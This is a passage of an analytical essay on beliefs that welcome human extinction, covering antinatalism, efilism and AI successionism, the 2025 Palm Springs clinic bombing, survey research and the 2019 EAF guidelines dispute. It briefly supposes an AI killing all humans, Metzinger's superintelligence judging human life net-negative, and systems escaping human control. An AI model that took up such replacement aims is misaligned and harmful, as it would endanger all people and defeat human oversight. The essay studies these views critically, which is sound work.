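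The argument draws partly on pessimism. Shiller cites Benatar to support his claim that human lives have long been nasty and short. In a footnote, he finds it about as plausible that we should eradicate all animal life on Earth and give its resources to artificial creatures, which would end the suffering of wild animals. Efilists would agree with the eradication. In *After The Humans Are Gone*, published in Philosophy Now, the philosopher Eric Dietrich argues that we should build intelligent machines and then usher in our own extinction, because humans do so much harm. He cites some biologists' estimate that up to 20 per cent of living species could become extinct within 30 years. The damage is real, but it is a reason to hand the Earth to machines only if they would treat other species better, and machines that covered the planet with data centres would not.

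Antinatalists and successionists disagree about replacing humanity with machines that can suffer. Benatar's asymmetry between pain and pleasure applies to any sentient being, so he would have to regard creating even a mostly happy machine as a harm. Metzinger's *Die mitfühlende Superintelligenz, die Böses schafft* (2017) describes a superintelligence that concludes that human life brings more suffering than joy. It would likewise have no reason to create new minds that suffered as much. If eight trillion machines replaced eight billion humans and only 1 per cent of the machines were miserable, there would be 80 billion miserable machines, ten times the number of humans they replaced. Mogensen notes that our treatment of animals may be a bad sign for how we would treat artificial minds that we regarded mainly as tools.

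People who want to change humanity do not necessarily want to end it. Transhumanists hope to use technology to extend and improve human lives, and the astronomer Milan Ćirković (2026), in *The penalty of Adams*, calls the supposed symmetry between transhumanism and antihumanism false. Some transhumanists do expect ordinary humans to disappear eventually, though, and whether they consider that the end of humanity depends on what they mean by "humanity".

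### What counts as humanity

Bostrom defines an existential risk as a threat to "Earth-originating intelligent life" or its potential. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" for *Homo sapiens* and any descendants, biological or not, of at least comparable moral status. If an AI killed all eight billion people and founded a flourishing civilisation of conscious machines, intelligent life from Earth would have survived under Bostrom's definition. Humanity itself might have survived under Greaves and MacAskill's, if the machines counted as our descendants. All three would still call the killing an atrocity, but they could not call it human extinction without changing their definitions.

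There is a sensible reason to define "human" broadly. Our descendants in a million years will probably belong to a different species, and few people would regard such slow change as a catastrophe. As Vox observes, "human" has never been a fixed category. But a definition broad enough to include those descendants may also include machines unrelated to them. Sutton told Patel that it is "our choice" whether to consider AIs part of humanity, but choosing to do so would not keep anyone alive or give children to couples who want them.

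The broad definition also makes successionism look more like ordinary concern for survival. If machines could finish humanity's science and make moral choices, a successionist could share the concerns behind many further-loss views and still see no loss if humans disappeared. Someone who objects to extinction because it would end human families would see an enormous loss, yet under this definition both could sign a statement against human extinction.

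According to AI Frontiers, Bostrom's former institute at Oxford sometimes separated "x-risk", the risk to intelligent life from Earth, from "hx-risk", the risk to humans. AI Frontiers considers this a way of playing down human extinction. The distinction can be used that way, but two terms are better than one that covers both, because people who use a separate term for the risk to humans must decide how much that risk matters to them. If an official asked an AI company's staff whether they wanted to prevent human extinction, someone who hoped no biological humans would be left by 2200 might honestly say yes. The official would learn more by asking whether they wanted the great-grandchildren of people now alive to have a place in the world.

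## What it would take for a belief to cause extinction, and the evidence

Whether people who would welcome human extinction are likely to cause it depends on what they do about their belief. An official who learned that some of an AI company's staff held this belief would still not know whether any of them was likely to cause extinction. The evidence about how such people act consists mainly of opinion surveys, a few personality studies, and one bombing.

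### The steps from belief to catastrophe

For a belief to lead to deliberate destruction, someone must hold it, conclude from it that humanity should be ended even by force, decide to act on that conclusion, and have the means to do so. Everyone else must then fail to stop them. Most of the philosophers Leslie feared never conclude that humanity should be ended by force. Benatar, for example, accepts extinction only if nobody kills anyone.

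Suppose a million people hold some belief. One in a hundred of them draws the violent conclusion, and one in a thousand of those tries to act on it, which leaves ten people. If one in a hundred of the ten has the means, and one in ten of those escapes detection, the expected number who succeed is

10 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.01.

These figures are invented, and real ones would be hard to find because each fraction has to describe only the people who remain after the previous step. For example, someone who has decided to kill everyone will look for the means to do it, so she is more likely to have them than a believer picked at random.

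The other three routes to extinction do not need all these steps. A finance minister who sees little wrong with extinction may cut funding for pandemic prevention without drawing any extreme conclusion. A couple who think birth is a harm can act fully on that belief by having no children.

| Route | Who has to act on the belief | What else has to happen | Time to change course |
|---|---|---|---|
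| Deliberate destruction | One person or a small group | They obtain the means to kill everyone, and nobody stops them | Possibly none |
| Neglect of prevention | The people who control budgets and safety rules | A disaster occurs that better precautions would have prevented | Until the disaster |
| Ceasing to have children | Nearly everyone, generation after generation | No group holds out and grows | Centuries |
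| Willing replacement | Nearly everyone, unless developers go ahead without asking | Someone builds machines that can manage without humans | Until the machines hold power |

### The chance that somebody tries

Deliberate destruction needs the fewest people, so the number who could attempt it matters a great deal. Suppose *N* people have the means, and each has a chance *p* of trying in any one year. The chance that at least one of them tries within *T* years is

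1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N* × *T*</sup>.

Here 1 − *p* is the chance that one person makes no attempt in a given year. *N* people living through *T* years make *N* × *T* person-years, and there is no attempt overall only if every person-year is free of one.

As an illustration, suppose that each person with the means to cause human extinction has a one-in-a-million chance of attempting it in any given year. Over 100 years, the chance of at least one attempt is about 0.1 per cent if ten people have the means and about 9.5 per cent if 1,000 people do. If 100,000 people do, an attempt is almost certain. New technology could therefore make humanity much less safe by giving more people the means, even if nobody became more inclined to violence.

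An attempt can fail. If only one attempt in a hundred would kill everyone, the chance that one of the 1,000 people succeeds within the century falls to about 0.1 per cent. The formula also assumes that people decide independently, but one attack might inspire imitators or frighten governments into taking the means away from everyone else.

A dangerous belief would raise *p* in the formula for those who hold it. Suppose it makes a person 100 times as likely to try, and one in 1,000 of the people with the means holds it. Their average yearly chance of trying then rises by about a tenth, and the chance that at least one of the 1,000 people tries goes from 9.5 to 10.4 per cent. If one in ten of them held the belief, the chance would be 66 per cent. Even a belief with a strong effect on those who hold it therefore adds little to the danger unless it is common among the few people who could do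 the damage.

Nobody knows the true value of *p*, but some people say they want everyone dead. Émile Torres, who distinguished the three families of views about extinction, has also studied people who might destroy the world if they could, and groups them mainly by motive. Some are religious believers who think the world must perish before a better one can come. Some are radical environmentalists. Others think killing everyone would prevent suffering, or have private grievances, such as the school shooters who wrote that they hated the whole human race. The Gaia Liberation Front, a fringe environmental group, calls humans a cancer on the biosphere and urges a lone person or small group to exterminate them.

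These cases show that some people reach the second step of the chain. They are weaker evidence about the later steps, because writing that everybody should die is easy, and none of these people has had a weapon that could kill everybody. The school shooters who wished for the end of humanity killed people they could reach. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect that expected an apocalypse, had money and trained scientists, but its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed about a dozen people.

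Torres's groups also overlap only partly with Leslie's list. Apocalyptic believers belong under religion, and a negative utilitarian who decided to kill everyone would belong under the prevention of suffering. But a young man who hates humanity because of how his classmates treated him did not get that hatred from a theory of value. If he later read a book by a pessimist, he might quote it in a farewell note even though it had not made him more dangerous.

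### The Palm Springs bombing

The case that best fits Leslie's fear is a 25-year-old man's bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, on 17 May 2025. The explosion killed him and injured four other people, as Raza and Tucker reported in *Authorities say suspect in California fertility clinic car bombing left behind 'anti-pro-life'* (2025). The FBI called the attack terrorism. The clinic had no patients that day, and all its embryos survived.

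Officials and researchers describe the bomber's beliefs somewhat differently. The Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*, a press release from June 2025, attributes the attack to "pro-mortalism, anti-natalism, and anti-pro-life ideology", which it summarises as the belief that nobody should be born without consenting to it and that non-existence is best. Pro-mortalists think it is better to stop existing, which does not follow from the anti-natalist view that it is better never to start.

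In *Murder of the Universe?*, Manfredi Pozzoli (2025), who studies online extremism, argues that the bomber was really an efilist. Pozzoli notes that the man used "efilism" and "pro-mortalism" interchangeably but hoped to rid the whole planet of "the disease of life", which is the efilists' aim. He chose a fertility clinic because he saw it as a symbol of the belief that people should have children. According to Pozzoli, nobody had previously linked efilism to ideological violence.

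The bomber also said that he meant to get people's attention, complained that social media companies censored efilism, and tried to broadcast the attack. Pozzoli thinks he was trying to join a line of earlier killers, whose style he copied although he shared few of their beliefs. So he may have chosen the target because of efilism but turned to violence because he wanted notoriety. One case cannot show whether he would have attacked something else if he had never heard of efilism.

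Other efilists were divided about violence before the attack. Pozzoli reports that several prominent figures had justified it, played it down or called for it, often imagining pregnant women as the victims. The efilist forum on Reddit had banned violent speech, though its moderators may have done so partly to keep Reddit from closing the forum. The Intercept (2025) reports that one well-known efilist, whose videos the bomber had recommended, posted a video denouncing the attack the next day.

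Benatar replied in The Philosophical Salon that journalists had paid too much attention to the bomber's antinatalism and too little to his pro-mortalism, which is much more clearly connected with killing. He added that killing people violates their right to decide for themselves when life has become worse than death, and that he had repeatedly opposed violence in the cause of antinatalism and defended a legal right to have children. He wrote that any view can be distorted, and that nobody condemns Christianity because some Christians have killed abortion providers, or veganism because some vegans have turned violent.

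Benatar is right that the bomber did not follow his argument. The comparison with Christianity and veganism is less reassuring, because beliefs can differ in how much of them a person must abandon before killing for them. A Christian who murders a doctor breaks a commandment of his own religion. An efilist who turns violent only has to give up the hope of ending life peacefully, which was never realistic. Benatar's antinatalism is somewhere in between. Like efilism, it holds that it would be better if there were no more people, but it also includes reasons against killing that a violent follower would have to reject.

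One attack can establish little about how dangerous a group is. According to The Independent, the efilist forum had over 12,000 members when Reddit closed it, hours after the bombing. If it had that many for ten years, which is a generous guess, one attack works out to about eight per million members a year. But a single attack is consistent with true rates from roughly one per 20,000 members a year to one per 5 million. The estimate is also likely to be too high, because nobody would have calculated it if the attack had not happened. The much larger antinatalist forum had over 230,000 members, most of whom presumably did no more than argue.

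None of these rates could serve as *p* in the formula, because the bomber attacked one building and did not try to kill everyone. He also failed badly by his own aim, since he prevented few births, if any, and his fellow efilists lost their forum within a day. This fits the argument that negative utilitarians have practical reasons to avoid violence, but the attack also shows that those reasons do not restrain everyone. It does not show that antinatalism makes its followers violent, and the peaceful lives of its leading defenders do not show that it never could.

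### Whether antinatalism attracts callous people

A belief could be dangerous because it changes people, or because it appeals to people who are already willing to do harm. To look for signs of the second, Schönegger (2021), in *What's up with anti-natalists?*, asked 194 Americans how far they agreed with four statements against having children. One summarised Benatar's asymmetry, and another restated it more briefly. The third was that humans do too much harm to go on reproducing, and the fourth was only that people should not have a child they expect to be miserable. They also completed questionnaires on depression and on three traits that psychologists call the dark triad: psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism, which is a cynical readiness to manipulate others.

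People with more psychopathic traits agreed more with the statements. The correlation was 0.62, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, so psychopathy scores accounted for about 39 per cent of the variation in agreement. Agreement also correlated with depression (0.54) and Machiavellianism (0.49). When 99 of the participants answered again two months later, the correlations with psychopathy and Machiavellianism were 0.50 and 0.47, while a weaker correlation with narcissism had disappeared.

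These figures are unusually high for personality research, and they may be partly an artefact, because someone who hurries through a survey ticking "agree" will appear both callous and antinatalist. Schönegger excluded 82 people who could not summarise one of the arguments, which would have removed many careless participants but perhaps not all. He also studied ordinary people, most of whom rejected the general arguments against having children. Participants' average agreement with Benatar's asymmetry was 2.5 out of 5. People who mildly dislike an argument may differ in character from people who strongly dislike it, without either group resembling committed antinatalists.

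*Dark personality traits and anti-natalist beliefs* (Meehan, Zeigler-Hill and Shackelford, 2022), a larger study of 448 Americans, found a similar but weaker pattern. It divided each dark trait into parts. Psychopathic meanness, which includes cruelty and a lack of empathy, correlated at 0.41 with the short statement that it is better not to exist and therefore wrong to have children, but at only 0.05 with the view that people should not have a child they expect to be miserable. Callous people thus tended to agree that having children is wrong in general, but showed almost no such tendency towards the narrower view, for which sympathy for a particular child is the obvious motive.

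Empathy seems to have little to do with whether people hold antinatalist views. Psychologists had previously measured these views with improvised sets of statements, so *Introduction and Validation of the Short Antinatalism Scale (S-ANS)* offers a tested set of five. Among 297 people, agreement with the five statements had a correlation of only −0.08 with sharing other people's feelings, which accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation. The correlation was −0.20 with satisfaction with one's own life and −0.43 with social conservatism, so politics predicted antinatalist views much better than lack of empathy did. In a separate study for the same article, 99 self-described antinatalists from Reddit scored far higher on the scale than the general public, but they did not answer any questions about empathy.

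People who refuse to have children on moral grounds do not seem unusually troubled either. *Exploring Psychopathology in Antinatalist and Childfree Individuals*, a study of 492 British adults without children, found no evidence that antinatalists were more psychologically distressed than the other participants. But only 35 participants were antinatalists, so the study could have missed a moderate difference.

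To judge the danger, we would need to measure callousness in a large group of committed antinatalists, which nobody has yet done. If the belief appeals to callous people, the average believer will be more likely than other people to harm others, even if the belief has made no one worse. Banning the books would then do little good, because their readers would be just as callous without them. But the books might also give callous people a respectable reason to do what they already wanted to do, and the studies can't rule this out because they only compare questionnaires.

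### What the public thinks about extinction

Humanity could go extinct through neglect if enough people did not care, even if none were callous. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78 per cent said yes. They then tested Parfit's claim that losing the last few people matters more than losing nearly everyone else. They described a world with no catastrophe, one where a catastrophe kills 80 per cent of people, and one where it kills everyone, and asked whether the difference was greater between the first and second worlds or between the second and third.

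Some participants read a version in which the victims were zebras, or in which people could no longer have children but did not die. Others read the original version with a reminder that humanity could have a long future if it survived, or with a statement that this future would be better than today in every way. The table gives the share who thought the second difference was greater, among those who ranked no catastrophe best and total loss worst.

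| Version | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophes kill people | 23% | 19% |
| Catastrophes kill zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Catastrophes make people sterile | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
| Promise of a much better future | 77% | 67% |

Most people therefore did not regard extinction as a special loss unless something drew their attention away from the victims or towards the future. In the first version, they judged much as Narveson would, probably without having read him. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the deaths and do not think about what comes afterwards. If so, people are usually indifferent to future generations because they don't think about them, and philosophers who defend that indifference are defending an attitude most people already have.

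These judgements also changed easily. Reading a few sentences about the long-term future roughly doubled the share of people who thought extinction uniquely bad, so reading a few sentences on the other side might reduce it. But people answered within a minute or so of reading the prompt, and the effect may not last until the next day.

Schubert and colleagues asked the 183 Americans whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, a question directly relevant to Leslie's worry about merely possible people. The average answer was close to neutral. Those who thought it does were more likely to call extinction bad, as Leslie would expect, but the correlation was only 0.22, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation. The correlation with optimism about the future was much stronger, at 0.51. Persuading people that the future will be good might therefore do more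 to make the public care about extinction than refuting Narveson would.

More recent surveys suggest that concern about extinction is also common in China. For *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked two groups of Americans and one group of Chinese people, 579 people in all, whether it would be good or bad if humanity died out within the next hundred years. Across the three groups, 66 to 70 per cent said bad, 21 to 27 per cent said neither, and 6.5 to 9 per cent said good.

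If the last group were equally common among all American adults, about 18 million Americans would think extinction is good. The true number may be much smaller, because the participants were online volunteers and some were probably joking or not paying attention. Even a tenth of 18 million would be nearly two million people, and almost none of them do anything to bring extinction about. Most people who hold such a belief evidently never get beyond the first step.

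It is also unclear what some of them meant. When Torres invited philosophers to take a survey on extinction, a commenter on Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?* objected that the statement "A world without humanity would, all things considered, be good" was ambiguous. It could mean that such a world would be good in itself, or only that it would be better than a world with people. Someone who thinks life is terrible for humans and animals alike might accept the second and reject the first.

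### Whether beliefs decide how much people want to prevent it

When Coleman and colleagues asked Americans only about extinction, 63 per cent agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. But when another group ranked eight goals, preventing extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. It ranked above only better transport and fewer car crashes.

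People ranked it low even though they generally thought extinction was possible and avoidable. The typical American put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent and the typical Chinese participant at 15 per cent, and 92 per cent of the Americans who were asked thought humanity could do something to reduce it. The typical American said the chance would have to be 30 per cent before extinction became the top priority. By that standard, a government could reasonably put other problems, such as hospitals, ahead of a one in four chance that everyone would die.

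Two experiments tested whether people would change their priorities if they reasoned differently. In the first, half of the 1,000 American participants began by saying how likely the death of a city of a million people would have to be for preventing it to become the top priority. This lowered the chance of extinction they would tolerate from 20 per cent to 9.5 per cent, but they gave extinction no more priority over healthcare or education than the other participants did. In the second experiment, some of the 568 participants took a short course on multiplying the chance of an outcome by its value. The course did not change their priorities either.

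These experiments count against a simple version of Leslie's argument, in which people work out how bad extinction is and then decide how much to spend on preventing it. If changing how people reason about risk does not change their priorities, changing their view of merely possible people may not either. But the experiments did not persuade anyone of a doctrine, and the training lasted at most 15 minutes. An adviser who has believed for twenty years that extinction is no tragedy might give different advice from a colleague who thinks it is the worst thing that could happen.

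Even so, public opinion is not an obstacle to more prevention. The typical American in the survey thought that the world spends 2 per cent of its income on reducing the risk of extinction and should spend 11 per cent. Concern for people alive today is enough to justify spending more.

### Why people have fewer children

Falling birth rates are the only one of the four routes to extinction that whole societies have visibly started on, and antinatalists would like them to fall further. If antinatalist arguments were causing the decline, many people without children should give moral reasons for not having them. In the British study of 492 adults without children, 234 did not want any, and the rest wanted children or were undecided. Of those 234, 35 gave moral reasons and the others gave personal, social or economic ones. Those with moral reasons were 15 per cent of the people who did not want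 children and 7 per cent of the whole group.

Even this probably overstates the influence of philosophy. "Moral reasons" can include worry about the climate or about being a bad parent, and a person may name a moral reason for a choice she would have made anyway. The participants were online volunteers, not a representative sample. The study also left out parents, although birth rates fall partly because parents have fewer children than their grandparents did.

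American research suggests something similar. The economists Melissa Kearney, Phillip Levine and Luke Pardue found that changes in the economy, public policy and contraceptive use explained little of the fall of about a fifth in the country's birth rate between 2007 and 2020. They suggested that young adults now have different priorities for work, leisure and family life. In 2024 the Pew Research Center reported that 57 per cent of childless Americans under 50 who did not expect to have children said a major reason was that they just didn't want to. Concern about the state of the world was a major reason for 38 per cent, and concern about the environment for 26 per cent.

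So beliefs do affect birth rates if "beliefs" includes what people want from life. But wanting a career or free time is very different from thinking that every birth is a harm. A woman who has no children because she enjoys her independence may be delighted when her sister has three, whereas a consistent antinatalist would regret it. A preference for a career or free time can also change when housing becomes cheaper or fathers do more of the work at home.

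This makes antinatalism less important to the danger but does not remove the danger, because a population can shrink for centuries without anybody believing that it should. The doctrine might matter more at a late stage, if governments tried to raise birth rates and a large minority thought it wrong to help them. At present there are far too few antinatalists for that, and most people do not seem to want humanity to die out. When Schubert and colleagues described a catastrophe that left everyone sterile but killed nobody, more than four in five participants ranked it as the worst of three possibilities.

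### How many people would accept replacement by AI

Surveys have covered replacement by AI much less than extinction in general. Critch's figures for AI professionals who are comfortable with extinction are one researcher's estimates, not poll results. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, who typically put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, at 5 per cent. That question was only about how likely the outcome is, so researchers who dread it could give the same answer as those who look forward to it.

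Surveys of the public have the opposite limitation, because their questions about value don't mention a successor. Coleman and colleagues defined extinction for one of their American groups as a future in which "no human being will ever live anymore", and 7 per cent called it good. Some of them may have been imagining wise machines, but others were more likely thinking of forests without people. The figures also don't show how many of those who called extinction bad would change their minds if conscious machines took humanity's place. A useful poll would describe the same end of humanity twice, once followed by an empty Earth and once by a flourishing civilisation of machines, and compare the answers.

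The views of a small number of developers matter more on this route than those of the public, just as the chance of an attack depends on who holds a belief as well as how many do. Suppose that five executives control the most advanced AI system, and that each has a 10 per cent chance of being comfortable with extinction for the sake of better machines, which is Critch's estimate for AI professionals. The chance that at least one of the five is comfortable with it is

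1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup> ≈ 41 per cent.

A single executive who is comfortable with humanity being replaced probably could not bring it about against the wishes of the other four. Being comfortable with an outcome also does not mean working towards it. The millions of Americans who may think extinction would be good, for example, are not plotting to cause it.

A developer of this kind would be more likely to do harm by being careless. If a system had a small chance of escaping human control, someone who thought its descendants might be worthy successors would have less reason to delay its release. The people creating the risk would then be neglecting to prevent it, and this could happen without anyone deciding that humanity should end. But a developer who dreads extinction may also release the system early, because she fears that a less careful competitor will release one first. Measuring how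 much successionism adds to the danger would require comparing the risks that the two developers actually take, and nobody has yet published such a comparison.

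## Whether to answer, discourage or guard against dangerous ideas

If someone did compare AI developers and found that successionists take greater risks than their colleagues, an AI company would have good reason to be careful about whom it put in charge of releases, but no reason to think successionism is false. How dangerous a belief is depends on what people do when they hold it, which usually has no bearing on whether it is true. Some beliefs are dangerous because they are correct, such as a belief about how to make a deadly virus.

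### When a theory advises against its own spread

Moral theories are a harder case because they are about what to do, including whether to teach them. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian who condemned a universal refusal to have children, saw that a utilitarian must judge the teaching of utilitarianism by its results. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) he concluded that it may be right to do or recommend privately what it would be wrong to advocate openly, because most people might misuse permission to break ordinary moral rules, while a careful few would use it well. He added that the case for such secrecy should "itself be kept esoteric", or known only to the few.

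Derek Parfit went further in 1984. He called a theory self-effacing if it implies that people should try to believe some other theory instead. Suppose a negative utilitarian has written a persuasive book. She expects it to win a thousand readers who will each prevent one unit of suffering, but also sees a 1 in 100 chance that it will inspire an attack causing 200,000 units. The expected harm is

0.01 × 200,000 = 2,000,

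twice the expected benefit, so by her own theory she should burn the manuscript. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack, the expected harm would be only 200 and she should publish.

Parfit denied that this would count against the theory's truth. He imagined a universe ruled by Satan, who knows which moral theory is true and makes belief in it have terrible effects. People would then have an excellent reason to believe something else, but the theory would still be true.

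A utilitarian can therefore accept everything Leslie claimed about the danger of a doctrine and still think the doctrine correct. If she wants humanity to survive, that danger gives her a reason to keep quiet about it. A pessimist has less reason to keep quiet, though he would still want to avoid inspiring violence.

On some theories of right action, however, a principle may be mistaken because it would lead to disaster if people generally accepted it. Rawls held that principles of justice must be ones that everyone could accept publicly. Rule consequentialists think an act is wrong if it breaks the rules that would have the best results if nearly everyone accepted them. Leslie could use such a theory against the principle that leaders may ignore possible people, if he could show that the results would be disastrous, but not against the claim that most lives contain more suffering than happiness,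 or that there is no objective value, because no choice of rules makes those claims true or false.

Bernard Williams called Sidgwick's position "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors. He objected to an elite that manages other people through beliefs it does not share. Concealment also creates a practical problem, because people who learn that a group hides some of its opinions for the general good have reason to doubt the rest of what it tells them.

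### The 2019 guidelines on writing about a bad future

In 2019 the Effective Altruism Foundation, a small organisation then based in Berlin, had to decide how openly its supporters should write about pessimism. It worked to reduce "s-risks", the risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. Many people who do this work give suffering priority over happiness, and the staff worried that readers might conclude that humanity should end.

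*EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes* (Vollmer, Torges and colleagues, 2019) describes three beliefs as dangerous in combination. The first is that the future will probably contain more bad than good. The second is that people should always do whatever they calculate to be best, even against common sense and the wishes of nearly everyone else. The third is that people should take their explicit ideas literally and look for unconventional ways of acting on them. The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) already discouraged the second belief and considered the third too central to effective altruism to discourage, so it decided to promote the first less as well.

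Vollmer and colleagues told writers to discuss practical ways of reducing s-risks, preferably without mentioning that the future could be bad overall. Writers who did mention this were to go "beyond academic norms" in presenting opposing arguments, put vivid descriptions of suffering in context, and imagine how their least sophisticated reader might take the text. Vollmer and colleagues meant this to apply to everything from social media to scholarly publications, and suggested that researchers could circulate some material privately. Their advice on risky content includes links to Metzinger's thought experiment about an antinatalist AI and Knutsson's paper on destroying the world, apparently as examples. They also told writers not to lie, and to "side with honesty" if it conflicted with cooperation.

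They gave moral and practical reasons. Violence would wrong its victims, and an attempt to cause extinction would probably fail and increase suffering. The foundation could also lose recruits, donors and access to research on AI safety merely by having a reputation for wanting extinction.

The guidelines were one of two sets written as part of a bargain. The other, *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* (Beckstead, 2019), was addressed to longtermists, who regard improving the far future as a leading moral priority and mostly expect it to be good. Beckstead asked them to acknowledge that a future without extinction might still contain great suffering, and to state when an argument assumed that future lives would be good on average. Bostrom, Ord, the philosopher William MacAskill and several organisations endorsed his document. Beckstead worked for the Open Philanthropy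 Project, a large grantmaker that awarded the foundation $1 million in July 2019, and was one of the two people who investigated that grant.

Knutsson, a doctoral student in Stockholm who had worked for the foundation's research institute, received both documents that month. He refused to endorse them, left the institute's website and published his criticism in October. By his account, a manager told him in effect that he could probably get funding if he followed the guidelines. Stefan Torges, a co-director, asked whether he had considered changing the title or abstract of his paper on world destruction, which a journal had already accepted. Jonas Vollmer, the other co-director, said that he, Vollmer, might have discouraged someone from posting about the paper online if the post had used a "world destruction" framing. Knutsson also gathered from a conversation that the foundation might not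 have received the grant without the guidelines.

He did not accuse the foundation's staff of malice, but he doubted that fear of violence was their partners' only motive. Several philosophers who endorsed Beckstead's document had promoted views close to traditional utilitarianism, which can also justify killing everyone. Beckstead asked longtermists to mention ideas that discourage extremism, and warned that naive calculation can lead to harm. But he did not ask them to stop writing that the future could be enormously valuable, though that belief could also lead someone to violence.

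Knutsson reported in November that he had asked Torges whether the grant had depended on the guidelines, and that Torges had declined to discuss it. The Open Philanthropy Project told Knutsson that it had nothing to add to its public page about the grant.

The Effective Altruism Foundation published the guidelines in its year-end review in December 2019. It conceded that it should have published them sooner and sought feedback more systematically. It described them as advice to write about pessimism with more nuance. It also said it expected them to make major funders more interested in s-risks, and cited the Open Philanthropy grant. That expectation supports Knutsson's suspicion that the guidelines and the money were connected, but it does not show that anyone paid for silence.

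A reader of the review thought the bargain was one-sided because longtermists only had to mention futures they already considered terrible, while people who prioritised reducing suffering had to cite arguments against their own values. The foundation replied that both documents recommended acknowledging moral uncertainty, that balanced arguments persuade more people, and that most of the feedback had been favourable. When asked about advocating voluntary extinction, it said this might inspire riskier writing, depending on how the author framed it.

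Knutsson (2020) recalls that the first version he saw was stronger than the later ones, but he no longer had a copy. Before publishing this second essay, he showed the relevant passage to both co-directors. One replied that it gave an inaccurate impression but did not say how. Knutsson also admits that he did not ask most of the people he criticised for comment before he first published, partly because he was worried about his safety.

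The foundation later became the Center on Long-Term Risk. After talking to Open Philanthropy staff, it extended its commitment to the guidelines until at least the end of 2022, according to its *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021*.

### Preventing harm and distorting the debate

Vollmer and colleagues had a reasonable fear. They knew of no violence by people who shared their concerns, but in 2025 an efilist bombed the clinic in Palm Springs. It is less clear that playing down pessimism was the best precaution. Suppose 10,000 people read about s-risks, of whom 20 per cent come to think the future will be bad, 2 per cent trust their own calculations above everything else, and 10 per cent take ideas literally. If these traits are independent, the number of readers with all three is

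10,000 × 0.2 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 4.

Halving any one of the fractions would leave two. But some of the three beliefs are better candidates for discouragement than others. The future may in fact be bad, whereas most pessimists agree with everyone else that people shouldn't trust their own calculations to that extent. The foundation could answer that it was already doing what it could about the second belief and that some readers would hold it anyway.

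The traits are probably not independent either. Someone who learns about pessimism from an article that also explains why violence would backfire may be less dangerous than someone who learns about it from an angry video. Guidelines influence conscientious writers most. If those writers stop discussing pessimism, a larger share of what people read about it will come from writers who do not care about guidelines.

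Knutsson mainly worries that efforts like these may leave pessimism "artificially underrepresented" in print. If 30 of 100 writers on the future expect it to be bad, and half of those 30 keep quiet, readers will find 15 pessimists among 85 writers, or 18 per cent instead of 30. Vollmer and colleagues made this worse by suggesting that authors mention how widely effective altruists accept the arguments against pessimism. Wide acceptance of a view is some evidence for it if people are free to disagree, but much weaker evidence if those who disagree have been asked to play down their disagreement.

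The foundation did not create this problem. Metzinger says that work on suffering "is not good for your academic career", and Knutsson adds that philosophers who hire and fund others may prefer people who share their optimism. Knutsson also reports that some philosophers with controversial views have had reason to fear for their safety. He recommends that more people speak openly about pessimism and antinatalism, partly because expressing unpopular views is safer when others do so too.

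Caution can also make an organisation's work harder to check. In a note to *CLR's Annual Report 2021*, the Center on Long-Term Risk says that it considers drawing attention to s-risks potentially harmful and therefore leaves much of its research unpublished. That may be wise if the research describes ways of causing terrible suffering, but outsiders cannot correct mistakes in research they have not seen.

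### Kulveit's explanation of why successionism spreads

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit thinks successionism is false and dangerous, but in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, published in October 2025, he mainly asks why it might spread even if it is false. He treats ideas as memes, units of culture that people copy, alter and pass on. Some spread because they are useful, and others because they relieve a conflict between things a person already believes.

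Kulveit uses a neuroscience theory in which the brain constantly predicts what it will perceive and tries to reduce its errors. Two beliefs that lead to contradictory predictions also produce error, which people feel as discomfort. If many people feel the same discomfort, they will try out and share various ideas, and the ideas that relieve it will tend to survive.

Kulveit finds five such tensions around AI. Many developers know the arguments that AI could be catastrophic, yet they are speeding it up and want to think of themselves as good. People who expect machines to surpass them are sad at the thought of becoming obsolete. Thinking about a catastrophe that destroys everything of value is painful. People want to be on the winning side of history. And they have learned from centuries of experience that technology makes life better, which is hard to reconcile with warnings that AI may end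 it. Successionism relieves all five tensions because it presents the developer as a hero, the outcome as inevitable and the future as good. Kulveit notes that other ways to relieve the first tension are more popular, such as believing that it is better for the good people to build powerful AI first.

Kulveit thinks successionists mostly recombine old ideas. They take contempt for humanity from misanthropes and some environmentalists, concern for machines from campaigns against racism and cruelty to animals, and the claim to know where history is going from many earlier ideologies. He also sees a resemblance to Italian Futurism, an artistic movement with close ties to fascism, in the investor Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which paraphrases the Futurists' founder on beauty and struggle. AI models may also help to spread successionism. Chatbots that claim to be conscious can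 win people's protection and attention, but companies have an incentive to train their chatbots to appear harmless and content. Kulveit therefore expects chatbots to favour milder themes, such as partnership between humans and AI.

As a defence, he recommends noticing the pressure. A person who finds a surprisingly neat answer to her worries about AI, especially one that makes her a hero, should pause and may need to tolerate the discomfort. He also wants better arguments for humanity. He warns against claiming that AI will never be very capable, which progress will refute, or flatly denying that machines could matter morally. He suggests arguing instead that humans could still become much wiser, individually and together, and should do so before they consider handing anything over. Replacing humanity now might permanently destroy valuable things that nobody yet understands.

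The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that someone could write much the same essay about AI safety. People who fear AI may also enjoy their belief because it gives them a heroic part in saving the world. Ngo thought it bad form to explain opponents' psychology before answering their arguments. He would have preferred three separate essays: a neutral one on how ideologies spread, then a refutation of successionism, and only then an account of why successionism spreads.

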